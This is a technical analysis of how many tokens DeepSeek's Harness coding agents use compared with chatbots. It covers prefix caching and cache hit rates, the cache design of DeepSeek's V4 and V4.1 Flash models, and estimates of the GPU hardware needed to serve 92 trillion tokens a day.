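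Other companies are moving in the same direction. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that work for days or weeks across many context windows, whereas earlier ones worked in a single session. 字母榜 reports that Claude Duet, an Anthropic assistant still in preview, checks a user's email and calendar only every few hours so that background work does not quickly use up the user's quota.

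The super-agent that DeepSeek released with the article is a research prototype. It works mainly with a single GitHub repository and lacks some of the features the article describes. It may act only when someone asks or a written rule allows it, but Smith (2026), in *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, warns of new problems with permissions, security and checking code. 雷峰网 tested the prototype in December for *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent* and found clear gaps in permission control and in how a person can step in. The test's model calls cost 3.99 yuan, enough for about 81 million tokens at the rate DeepSeek used for its trial credit. The prototype had been public for only four days by November 4, so it can explain very little of the 92 trillion tokens a day.

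## What measurements show about agents and chatbots

凤凰网 described the 60 million tokens per user as the first evidence that agents push demand for computing to a new order of magnitude. Agents do use far more tokens than chatbots, but researchers had measured this before November. In December 2025, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied OpenRouter traffic in connection with a shift from single-pass answers to multi-step reasoning. Their sample was 100 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 92 trillion that Harness users now use in a day. Later studies measured the gap between agents and chatbots, and its size depends heavily on whether one compares single requests, whole tasks or a user's whole day.

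### Tokens per coding task

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent has to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and automatic tests check the fix. Each model attempted every task four times in OpenHands, an open-source harness. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single coding question answered without tools, and most of the extra tokens were input.

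On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved. Some of the models that used more tokens, including Kimi K2, opened and edited more files, and about half of those actions repeated an earlier one on the same file. None of the eight was a DeepSeek model, so the Harness average may partly reflect model behavior that these results do not cover.

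Benchmark tasks also differ from daily work. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compares SWE-bench with real requests to coding agents and finds that the benchmark consists mostly of programming and bug fixing, while the real requests cover a wider mix of activities. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) therefore collected logs of their own everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and 357,161 requests to the models, made by 43 developers over about eight months. A session is one continuous exchange with the agent and can contain several instructions from the user.

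The average request contained about 154,000 tokens, and the average session used 84 requests and 12.9 million tokens. A single instruction from the user led to about nine requests and 1.4 million tokens. When the context grew from one request to the next, it grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average, close to the 2,000 assumed in the worked example above. Most sessions were much smaller than the average. At list prices, the mean session cost $9.70 and the median $0.61, because a few very long sessions accounted for most of the spending.

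Use per person varies even more. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) covers one developer at Pegatron, a company in Taipei, over two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Claude Opus in Claude Code and consumed 15.3 billion tokens, or 548 million a day. In the second, the developer used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own hardware with the Opencode harness, and consumed 0.91 billion, or 32 million a day. The amount of new code was similar, at about 76,000 and 80,000 lines. The 43 TraceLab developers averaged about 5 million tokens a day each, though this includes days without use, and some developers may have contributed logs for only part of the period. The Harness average of 60 million is well within this range.

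### Input and output

Two other studies help show how the tokens divide between input and output. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, made 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent software, reports the tokens used to produce the study itself. For eight days in August, Claude Code built the test software, ran the experiments and revised the analysis.

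*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests to a commercial inference platform between April 2025 and April 2026. This is general traffic, which includes chat and role-play as well as coding.

| Source | Use | Input tokens per output token | Output as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon and colleagues | All text requests to one platform | 14 | 6.6% |
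| Smékal | Five benchmark tasks, Kimi K3 | 36 | 2.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | One developer, GLM | 178 | 0.56% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex | 294 | 0.34% |
| *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* | One research project, Claude Code | 437 | 0.23% |
| Peng and colleagues | The same developer, Claude Opus | 760 | 0.13% |

The ratio of input to output tokens rises with the length of the context. Smékal's tasks began with prompts of about 2,000 tokens or less and typically took 12 to 38 steps, so the context stayed short. Peng's developer sent about 480,000 input tokens with each Claude request. In the traffic Nixon and colleagues studied, MiniMax-M2.5, which customers use heavily for coding and agents, had longer inputs and shorter outputs than DeepSeek-V3.2, which they use mainly for chat and role-play. The ratio also rose across the whole platform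 over the year.

These measurements support the earlier conclusion that almost all of the 92 trillion tokens are input. At TraceLab's output share, the average Harness user would receive about 200,000 output tokens a day, which one stream of V4-Flash-0731 could write in less than half an hour. At Smékal's output share, the user would receive 1.6 million, which would take the same stream about three and a half hours.

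### Runs of the same task

An agent rarely solves the same problem exactly the same way twice. Bai and colleagues found runs of one task that differed by a factor of 30 in total tokens. On average, though, the run that used the most tokens out of four used only about twice as many as the run that used the fewest.

Smékal ran each setting 15 times and found that costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the usual amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. The two studies' results for ordinary variation are therefore consistent, and a 30-fold difference is rare.

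The user's choices affected cost more than chance did. When Smékal shortened a full task description to a brief statement of what the user wanted, the cost rose by 30% on average, with increases ranging from 13% to 115% across tasks. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the average cost per run from $0.12 to $0.56. Cost and token use rose and fell almost together in these experiments.

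Neither people nor models are good at predicting how many tokens a task will use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need. Of the tasks the experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When the models inspected a task and forecast their own use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and their forecasts were usually too low. In Matty Smith's *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (2026), Jiaxin Pei, a member of the group, says this unpredictability prevents companies from charging for agents by result. Measurement worked better for Smékal, who reduced the typical error in predicting a new task's cost from 161% to 36% with one trial run costing 11 cents.

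Random variation matters to someone paying for a single task, but it largely averages out over the millions of runs behind the Harness total. A model's typical behavior and default settings do affect the total, because they shift every run in the same direction. A new DeepSeek model that rereads files less often could lower the 60 million figure even if people kept using Harness for the same things.

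### Whether more tokens bring better results

When a coding agent uses extra tokens, it is often stuck. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Models also kept working on problems they could not solve. On the 100 tasks that none of the eight models solved, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on the tasks they all solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

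On four of Smékal's five tasks, Kimi K3 succeeded in at least 98% of runs at all levels of reasoning effort taken together, so it must have succeeded in at least 94% at the lowest level. Going from the lowest level to the highest could therefore improve the success rate on these tasks by at most six percentage points, but it multiplied the cost by between 3.6 and 6.5. Extra effort might help more on harder tasks.

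Extra tokens appear more useful in web research than in the repeated coding runs. In *multi agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reports that token use alone explains about 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. On Anthropic's internal research test, a group of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. In one of Anthropic's examples, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the task was to find all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A group of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched them one after another and failed. The group used its extra tokens to search more companies, while the agents in the coding runs often used theirs to read the same file again.

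The results from Peng's developer are weak evidence that using more tokens helps with coding too. Repairs made up 75% of the developer's code changes with GLM and 46% with Claude, which used 17 times as many tokens. But the model, the harness and the difficulty of the work all changed between the two periods, so the lower share of repairs may have little to do with the number of tokens. The figure of 60 million tokens per Harness user is similarly weak evidence of how much useful work the agents completed.

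### Data analysis and research

Few published measurements cover work other than programming. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a data analysis pipeline that used 6.48 million tokens on 500 prompts, or about 13,000 per prompt. The pipeline stores the results of earlier steps and can reuse them without calling the model. If it had called the model for every step, with the same average number of tokens per call, each prompt would have taken about 60,000 tokens.

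Even the higher number is only about a twenty-third of what one TraceLab instruction used, although the pipeline takes about 11 steps per prompt and a TraceLab instruction led to only nine requests. The pipeline uses less because it makes short, separate calls, whereas a coding agent sends a long record each time. Output slightly exceeded input in the pipeline. An analyst who lets Harness explore a dataset over dozens of steps in one session would probably see numbers closer to those for coding.

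The research project in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* used 1.66 billion tokens in eight days, or about 208 million a day, more than three times the Harness average. It is a single project, and much of the work was writing and running software, so it is weak evidence of how many tokens reading papers or drafting reports would use.

*FineServe* (2026), a study of global inference traffic, finds that types of task differ much more in input length than in output length. If office work with short records makes up a large share of Harness use, the average for programmers must be well above 60 million.

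### A chatbot baseline

ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, give a reasonable idea of how long messages are. Engineers often use them to test inference software. In the ShareGPT sample used in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), the user's first message averages 267 tokens and the reply 311. *Threshold-Based Exclusive Batching for LLM Inference* (2026) reports corresponding averages of 105 and 280 tokens for another ShareGPT sample, and an average reply of 310 tokens for WildChat.

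The length of conversations is less certain. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of commercial inference traffic, reports an average of 3.5 turns. Requests from multi-turn conversations make up less than 10% of the DeepSeek-R1 traffic in that study, so the average probably leaves out people who ask one question and stop. The WildChat sample averages 9.3 turns, but it includes only conversations of at least six turns.

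The baseline here uses 3.5 turns, the longer ShareGPT messages, and 1,000 tokens of standing instructions, as in the earlier chat example. The formula for resent history then gives:

input: 3.5 × (1,000 + 267) + 578 × (3.5 × 2.5 / 2) ≈ 6,960 tokens

output: 3.5 × 311 ≈ 1,090 tokens

The total is about 8,050 tokens per conversation, or 2,300 per message. The baseline uses ten messages per person per day, which is an assumption, not a measurement. That makes about three conversations and 23,000 tokens per person per day.

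This estimate is low for someone who works with long documents. In the first ShareGPT sample, 99% of opening messages are no longer than 3,264 tokens. If a 30,000-token report were attached and resent at every turn, the conversation would use about 14 times as many tokens. Reasoning before each answer would also add to the total.

### Per request, per task and per day

The next table compares this baseline with TraceLab and Harness. For the task comparison, an agent's whole session stands against a whole chatbot conversation.

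| Comparison | Agent tokens | Chatbot tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 154,000 (TraceLab) | 2,300 | 67 |
| One task | 12.9 million (TraceLab) | 8,050 | 1,600 |
| One user for one day | 59.7 million (Harness) | 23,000 | 2,600 |

An agent's request is about 67 times as long as a chatbot's because it includes a much longer record. An agent's task also takes 84 requests, 24 times as many as the 3.5 in a chatbot conversation, so it uses about 1,600 times as many tokens (67 × 24). The daily ratio is another 1.6 times higher because the Harness average equals 4.6 TraceLab sessions a day, compared with 2.9 conversations for the assumed chatbot user.

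The task ratio is the best supported, since Bai and colleagues got 1,200 with different models, tasks and chats. The daily ratio is the weakest because it depends heavily on how much the chatbot user chats. It would be about 520 if they sent 50 messages a day, and about 7,400 if they had only one short conversation. It is also based on the average Harness user, who may use far more tokens than the typical one.

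Anthropic's estimate that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats is much lower than any of these. Its chats may have included long attachments, and its agents may have done many short jobs. Even in TraceLab, half of the instructions led to at most two requests. The average over everything people ask an agent to do can therefore be far below the average for a demanding coding task.

The press claim was about computing, and the ratios above overstate the difference in computing because most of an agent's input is cache hits. Excluding cache hits, the model processed about 590,000 tokens in the average TraceLab session, including 44,000 of output. The baseline conversation needs about 3,000, including 1,090 of output, if the provider reuses everything it can. By this count, an agent's task involves about 200 times as many tokens overall and about 40 times as many output tokens. The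 gap is still more than an order of magnitude, as 凤凰网 wrote, but much smaller than the ratio of total tokens.

### What the Harness average can add

DeepSeek's figure is valuable mainly because it covers 1.54 million people a day, while the studies cover benchmark runs, 43 developers and a few individuals. It shows that enough people use agents as heavily as a working programmer does to produce 92 trillion tokens a day on one company's service.

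The average number of tokens per Harness user cannot show how many more tokens an agent needs than a chatbot, because DeepSeek published no matching figure for its chatbot. It also did not break down the Harness total by type of task. A higher average next year could mean longer tasks, more tasks per person, a model that uses more tokens for the same work, or a larger share of programmers among users.

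The average also doesn't show how many requests people send. If Harness requests were as long as those in TraceLab, 60 million tokens would be about 390 requests per user per day, and the whole service would handle around 600 million requests a day. Each user would send only 130 a day if requests were as long as the Claude Code requests in the eight-day research project, and about 810 if they were as long as the GLM requests that Peng and colleagues recorded.

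## How caching makes repeated tokens cheap

DeepSeek caches the results of processing text on disk for days, so the model seldom has to reprocess text that an agent repeats. If the cache hit rates that researchers and users have measured also hold for Harness, the model processes only about 1 to 4 trillion of Harness's 92 trillion daily tokens from scratch.

### What the model stores for each token

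A language model passes text through a series of layers, 61 of them in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In each layer, attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. For each later token, it also computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the earlier keys to determine which tokens matter. It then mixes those tokens' values into its result. The KV cache stores the keys and values of all tokens so far.

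A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it. If two requests begin with the same 200,000 tokens, the keys and values for that stretch are the same, so the server can reuse them. Engineers call this prefix caching. If the fifth token differs, the keys and values for every token after it differ too, even where the wording is identical. The server can therefore reuse only the stretch from the first token up to the first difference.

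The stored results take up far more space than the text. *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of memory for AI inference, gives the usual formula:

bytes = 2 × tokens × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values, and a KV head is one of several sets of keys and values in a layer. A conventional model with 61 layers, eight KV heads of 128 numbers each and two bytes per number needs about 250,000 bytes of cache per token. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the cache is about 60,000 times as large as the text.

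### One request, from disk to reply

DeepSeek introduced disk caching for its API in August 2024 and said it was probably the first large provider to do so (DeepSeek, 2024). Its models already had an unusually small KV cache, so storing it on cheap disks was practical. For a 128,000-token prompt that mostly repeated earlier text, caching cut the wait for the first output token from 13 seconds to half a second. Caching is on by default, and each user's cache is separate.

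According to DeepSeek's current guide, *Context Caching*, the service saves a prefix at the end of each input and each output, and at fixed intervals in long texts. To use the cache, a new request must match one of these saved prefixes in full. An agent's requests normally do, but a second question about the same financial report does not, because it doesn't contain the whole first request. The service then detects the opening that the two requests share and saves it, so a third question can reuse it.

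The hundredth request of the 200-step task described earlier contains 218,000 tokens, of which at most 2,000 are new. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an experimental version of DeepSeek's in-house inference system would handle it. A scheduler assigns the request to two GPUs, one for prefill (processing the input) and one for decode (generating the output). The system reads the stored results for the first 216,000 tokens from solid-state disks into a server's main memory, then moves them into the prefill GPU one layer at a time. That GPU computes keys and values only for the new tokens.

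The complete cache then goes to the decode GPU, which writes the reply token by token. Whenever the GPU fills a block of, say, 64 tokens, the system saves that block to disk for the next request. Zhu and colleagues found signs that the servers behind Claude and GPT-5.5 instead usually discard the results for generated tokens and process the reply again as new input.

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single AMD GPU, which give an idea of the time caching saves. Without a cache, the GPU processed 10,000 to 13,000 input tokens per second, so a request of 30,000 tokens would take 2.3 to 3 seconds. With a stored prefix, it processed new tokens no faster, at 5,000 to 16,000 per second, but a typical step in the study's coding traces added only about 350 tokens, which take less than a tenth of a second.

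### Hit rates in agent work and in chat

DeepSeek has not published a cache hit rate for Harness, but several other sources give rates for coding agents, including two users of DeepSeek's models. One user posted a day's token counts from the OpenCode harness on Hacker News, a discussion forum. Reasonix's *Real-world cache hit*, published by the makers of another harness, includes the other user's data.

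| Source | Workload | Share of input tokens that hit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex | 95.7% |
| Hacker News | One user's day, OpenCode with DeepSeek | 97.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek's traces of coding tasks | 98.7% |
| Reasonix | One user's day on DeepSeek's API | 99.82% |

The 98.7% is calculated from average lengths, 429 new tokens in a context of 32,700, so it assumes a cache that never loses anything. Reasonix had a reason to pick a flattering day, but the day it picked was not a small one, since the costs it lists imply about 436 million input tokens, seven times the Harness average. *TripleKV* (2026) cites a wider range for agents, from 84.6% to 99.5%, when the cache has enough room. The mix that Artificial Analysis uses for its average prices implies only 78%, which looks too low for coding agents.

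Small differences between these rates matter because cache misses cause most of the computation. If the 92 trillion tokens include cache hits and are nearly all input, a hit rate of 95.7% leaves 4.0 trillion tokens to process a day, and 98.7% leaves 1.2 trillion. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, only about 430 million of the 54.9 billion input tokens were new, so a cache that kept everything would have reached about 99.2%. The actual rate was lower mostly because results expired while the developers were reading or thinking. DeepSeek keeps results much longer, so Harness's rate is probably closer to 98.7%.

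Cache hit rates for chat vary more. In the short chatbot conversation used as a baseline earlier, at most 72% of the input tokens could be hits, because the first message is a large part of the total. DeepSeek said in 2024, before agents were common, that caching saved its users over 50% on average. A hit then cost a tenth as much as new input, so at least 56% of input tokens must have been hits. The rate can be much higher in long chats. *TripleKV* cites a study in which up to 99% of the input processing was for text the model had already processed.

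On the inference platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, most requests reused either almost all of their input or almost none. The DeepSeek models, which were used heavily for chat, had many requests with no reuse, while MiniMax-M2.5, the favourite for coding, had more requests with medium to high reuse.

### What breaks a match

A small change near the start of the context can be very expensive. Suppose a user installs a plugin just before the 218,000-token request above. Its 1,700 tokens of tool descriptions can force the model to process nearly 220,000 tokens again, as many as it would process in about 110 ordinary steps. Editing an early message, reordering the tools or putting the current time in the system prompt has a similar effect. Morph, a company that hosts models, advises developers to put the system prompt first, then the tool descriptions, then the history, and to keep this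 opening byte-for-byte identical across requests.

Harness's append-only log makes cache hits more likely because each request can begin with an exact copy of the last one. Hits are not guaranteed, because a plugin can change what goes into each request. A plugin that adds a reminder at the end of the context causes misses only for the reminder itself, but one that inserts it near the start, or shortens an old tool result to save space, makes everything after that point a miss. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to models, writes that Harness injects context aggressively, but this has little effect on the cache if the additions go at the end. A developer can look for the cause of misses, because DeepSeek's API returns the number of hits and misses for each request and Harness's log shows where each piece of context came from.

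A harness deliberately breaks the match when it compacts the conversation. Compaction happened at least once in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. In the worked example, compacting every 50 steps would lower the hit rate from 99.0% to about 97.1%, assuming the standing instructions still hit the cache. But new tokens would rise only from 418,000 to about 448,000, while cached tokens would fall from 43.4 million to 15.2 million. A user on Hacker News reports a hit rate of about 99.9% on DeepSeek's API with a harness that never compacts, but that harness may be resending a lot of text that a summary could have replaced.

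Stored results also expire. With Claude Code and Codex, cache misses began after five idle minutes, and after an hour almost every request missed. The hit rate was 97.5% for requests that followed a tool result but 84.4% for those that followed a message from the user. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agent sessions in commercial use often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps.

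DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a minimum storage time of 72 hours for the main part of the cache, so a user can continue the next morning without a cache miss. Zhu and colleagues calculated that extending the storage time from five minutes to an hour would raise the hit rate from about 94% to 98.6%, but would take 2.7 times as much space for idle sessions.

On many services, a hit also depends on which machine receives the request. Cloudflare asks developers to send an identifier with each request so that it can route a session to the same copy of the model. Routing requests this way conflicts with spreading the load evenly. When the platform studied by Nixon and colleagues was busy, it spread one user's requests over many machines, which then stored copies of the same text. DeepSeek's shared disk storage reduces this problem because any server that can reach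 it can load the cached results.

Overload can make a cache fail when it would be most useful. *ThunderAgent* (2026) describes servers that ran out of GPU memory, deleted an agent's cache while it waited for a tool, and then had to recompute it when the tool finished. This made requests take up to 7.14 times as long. In the experiments in *Inside the Trap* (2026), a burst of 200 extra sessions pushed the hit rate to zero, and it was still at zero when the last of those sessions had finished. Runs without a burst stayed at about 95%. Keeping a copy of the cache on disk protects against this if the storage network can deliver it fast enough.

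### How V4 and V4.1 Flash shrink the cache

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention that alternate through most of the model. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. For each new token, a small component called the indexer scores the entries and selects the most relevant, 1,024 in V4 Pro and 512 in V4 Flash. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed in a "sliding window" so the model retains the exact details of recent text.

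With a million tokens of context, a Compressed Sparse Attention layer holds 250,000 entries, and each new token in V4 Pro uses 1,024 of them. A Heavily Compressed Attention layer holds about 7,800. At this length, V4 Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, and 10% as much cache. V4 Flash uses 10% as much computation and 7% as much cache as V3.2.

The developers of vLLM, widely used open-source inference software, estimate that the cache takes up 83.9 GiB for a V3.2-style model and 8.7 times less for V4. Storing the numbers at lower precision roughly halves V4's cache again, to just under 5 GiB. This is close to DeepSeek's own figure of about 2% of the cache in a conventional design.

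V4.1 Flash keeps the compression, the selection and the sliding window, but drops Heavily Compressed Attention. It saves most of its space by computing entries for the long-term cache in only four of its 40 layers and reusing them in later layers. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the other stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes about 356 bytes, including the key for the indexer, so the cache uses about 890 bytes per token.

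The table compares these designs, leaving out the sliding window. The middle column uses the average request in the logs of Zhu and colleagues.

| Design | Per token | 154,000-token request | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 61 layers, 16-bit | 250 KB | 38 GB | 250 GB |
| V3.2-style, 16-bit | 86 KB | 13 GB | 86 GB |
| V4 Pro | about 5 KB | 0.8 GB | 5 GB |
| V4 Flash | about 3.6 KB | 0.5 GB | 3.6 GB |
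| V4.1 Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.14 GB | 0.89 GB |

V4.1 Flash also reduces the compute that cache misses require. The first 20 layers produce everything the long-term cache needs, so most input tokens skip the other 20. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

The sliding window is awkward to keep on disk because it is uncompressed and every layer has its own. For V4, DeepSeek saves it only at the end of each input and each output, which helps explain why a request has to match a saved prefix in full. Even so, the windows take up nearly half of the disk cache. With V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek keeps them in the servers' main memory for only a few minutes. If a user comes back later, the model processes the last 128 tokens of the stored text again to rebuild an approximate window. An exact reconstruction on V4 Pro would require processing about 7,800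 tokens again. DeepSeek found that the approximation barely affects the quality of replies. The disk cache of V4.1 Flash is about an eighth the size of V4 Flash's.

### What a cache hit still costs

The most obvious drawback of caching is the storage it needs. If all Harness traffic ran on V4.1 Flash and included 1.2 to 4 trillion new tokens a day, storing 72 hours of results would take about 3 to 11 petabytes.

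Moving the data is a larger job, because the system loads the same prefix again at every step. About 90 trillion cached tokens a day at 890 bytes each come to 80 petabytes, or 0.9 terabytes per second on average. A typical AI server has a storage connection of up to 400 gigabits per second, so the average load would fill about 19 of these connections, and more at busy times.

Loading a larger cache can slow the whole system. Wu and colleagues calculated that V3.2 had to load about 22 gigabytes for every quadrillion calculations on their coding traces, and they found GPUs idle while waiting for data. The prefill servers' storage connections were full, while the decode servers' were mostly unused. When they loaded data through both, the system handled on average 1.96 times as much live traffic. V4.1 Flash has a much smaller cache, which should relieve the same bottleneck.

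The cache also occupies GPU memory while the model writes its reply. The caches for a thousand average requests at once would take up about 137 gigabytes on V4.1 Flash, compared with 38 terabytes for the conventional design.

Each new token still needs attention over the stored ones. In V4.1 Flash, some indexers score every entry in the context, while later ones search a shortlist of at most 16,384 entries. Each layer then uses only 512 entries plus the window, so the computation per output token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

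These costs are small per token but add up over a long task. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, cached input cost only about a tenth as much per token as new input but made up 59.5% of the API cost. DeepSeek offers a larger discount, charging about a thirtieth as much for cached input as for new input, according to its *Models & Pricing*.

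## How much hardware 92 trillion tokens a day needs

About 1,750 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs could probably handle Harness's 92 trillion tokens a day, with spare capacity for busy hours. On Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, the same work would take about 3,800. The plausible range runs from about 600 Blackwell GPUs to nearly 13,000 Ascend chips, because DeepSeek has not said how the tokens divide between input and output or which chips process them.

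### Tokens per second

Spread evenly over a day, the total is:

92,000,000,000,000 tokens / 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.06 billion tokens per second

The hardware loads stored results for cache hits, computes new input in prefill, and generates output in decode. In the coding-agent measurements described earlier, cache hits made up about 96% to nearly 100% of input, and output made up 0.13% to 2.7% of all tokens. A mix of 97% cache hits, 2% new input and 1% output fits both ranges. 龙 reports in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* that an investment researcher called Zephyr assumed the same mix to estimate what DeepSeek's GPUs earn.

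| Kind of token | Share | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cache hits | 97% | 1.03 billion |
| New input | 2% | 21.3 million |
| Output | 1% | 10.6 million |

### Which model does the work

DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, belong to many small subnetworks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters, and their number determines most of the computation the token needs.

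*DeepSeek-V4* lists 284 billion parameters for V4 Flash, 13 billion of them active, and 1.6 trillion for V4 Pro, 49 billion of them active. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 8 billion of them for an input token and 16 billion for an output token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists another 196 billion in Engram, a memory component that the model accesses only sparsely.

Harness traffic in early November probably ran almost entirely on V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek (2026) retired V4 Flash when it released V4.1 Flash on September 10. Four days later, it began sending all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash as well, and said it would do so until V4.1 Pro was ready.

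### A first bound from arithmetic

For each token, the chip multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per active parameter per token. A simple bound uses V4 Flash's 13 billion active parameters for every token:

2 × 13 billion × 1.06 billion ≈ 28 billion billion operations per second

Suppose a chip can perform a million billion operations per second (1 petaflop per second) and achieves 30% of that in practice. Computing every token would take about 92,000 chips. If 95% of the tokens were cache hits and needed no computation, it would take about 4,600.

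V4.1 Flash lowers both numbers. Computing every token would take about 57,000 chips. With the 97/2/1 mix, the calculation is:

new input: 2 × 8 billion × 21.3 million ≈ 0.34 billion billion operations per second

output: 2 × 16 billion × 10.6 million ≈ 0.34 billion billion operations per second

New input and output tokens together need about 2,300 chips. Each group accounts for half of that, because there are twice as many new input tokens as output tokens, but each one uses half as many parameters.

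The speed and the 30% are assumptions. The bound leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from memory, the transfer of cached results, communication between chips, and spare capacity for busy hours. It also leaves out attention over long contexts, which is a small part of the work for V4.1 Flash but a larger part for older models.

### Why output needs more hardware than input

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies the parameters. If the chip above reads 4 terabytes per second from memory and each parameter takes one byte, it can perform 250 operations in the time it takes to read one parameter. Processing a token takes only two operations per parameter, so the chip has to use each parameter for about 125 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

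An output token in V4.1 Flash uses only about one in 35 of the parameters, so the hardware must process about 4,300 tokens together for the average parameter to be used for 125 of them. The ratio is similar in prefill, where most tokens skip half of the layers. Prefill processes a request's new tokens together, so three requests with 1,500 new tokens each are enough, and arithmetic is the main limit on its speed.

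During decode, each reply normally contributes one token per pass through the model, so about 4,300 replies must be in progress on the same group of chips to keep the arithmetic units busy. With fewer, memory bandwidth limits the speed because the chips spend most of their time loading parameters from memory.

Harness has enough traffic to fill such groups. DeepSeek reports a speed of 138 tokens per second per reply for its Ascend chips. At that speed, 10.6 million output tokens per second would mean generating about 77,000 replies at once.

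The parameters also have to be spread over many chips. If eight chips share V4.1 Flash, each holds 69 gigabytes of parameters and takes 17 milliseconds to read them, which allows at most 58 passes per second. With 64 chips, each holds 8.6 gigabytes and takes about 2 milliseconds. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, expert parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the experts and receives all the tokens that need them.

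This requires fast links between the chips, because tokens move between experts at every layer. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) attributes the strong results of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 to its 72 GPUs being joined by such links. Groups of eight GPUs that communicate over a slower network reach their limit much earlier.

Speculative decoding produces more than one token per pass. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together, which takes little longer than computing one token when memory is the bottleneck. But in very large batches, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in decode too, and Shan and colleagues found that checking the guesses could then take more time than it saved. DeepSeek's version, DSpark, proposes five tokens but checks only those the main model is likely to accept. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*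 that this raised throughput in live service by 6% compared with always checking all five.

### A check against DeepSeek's figures from 2025

In March 2025, DeepSeek published enough data to test this kind of estimate. The data covered one day of serving V3 and R1, two earlier models with 37 billion active parameters each. The service received 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were cache hits, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each, or 1,814 GPUs, and peaked at 278 servers.

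An H800 performs about 1 petaflop per second at 16-bit precision, so the assumptions above apply fairly well. The 434 billion tokens that were not cache hits would need:

434 billion × 2 × 37 billion / 86,400 / 0.3 petaflops ≈ 1,240 GPUs

DeepSeek used 1.46 times as many. An estimate based on benchmark speeds is also too low, by a similar amount. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an attempt to match DeepSeek's system with SGLang, an open-source inference program. Each server, with eight H100 GPUs, processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. At those speeds, DeepSeek would have needed 146 servers for the day's tokens, but it used 1.55 times that many on average.

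The benchmark used 2,000-token inputs and a steady load, but real contexts were longer and traffic varied. Multiplying the idealised hardware estimate by about 1.5 is therefore a reasonable correction for a live service. Applying this correction to the bound for V4.1 Flash gives about 3,300 chips of the 1-petaflop class.

### Estimates from DeepInfer

DeepInfer is the software DeepSeek uses to run its models for customers. DeepSeek open-sourced it on October 20, 2026, and added the production code for Huawei's Ascend chips on December 1. DeepInfer supports only V4.1 Flash and runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950, but not on older Nvidia chips (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*).

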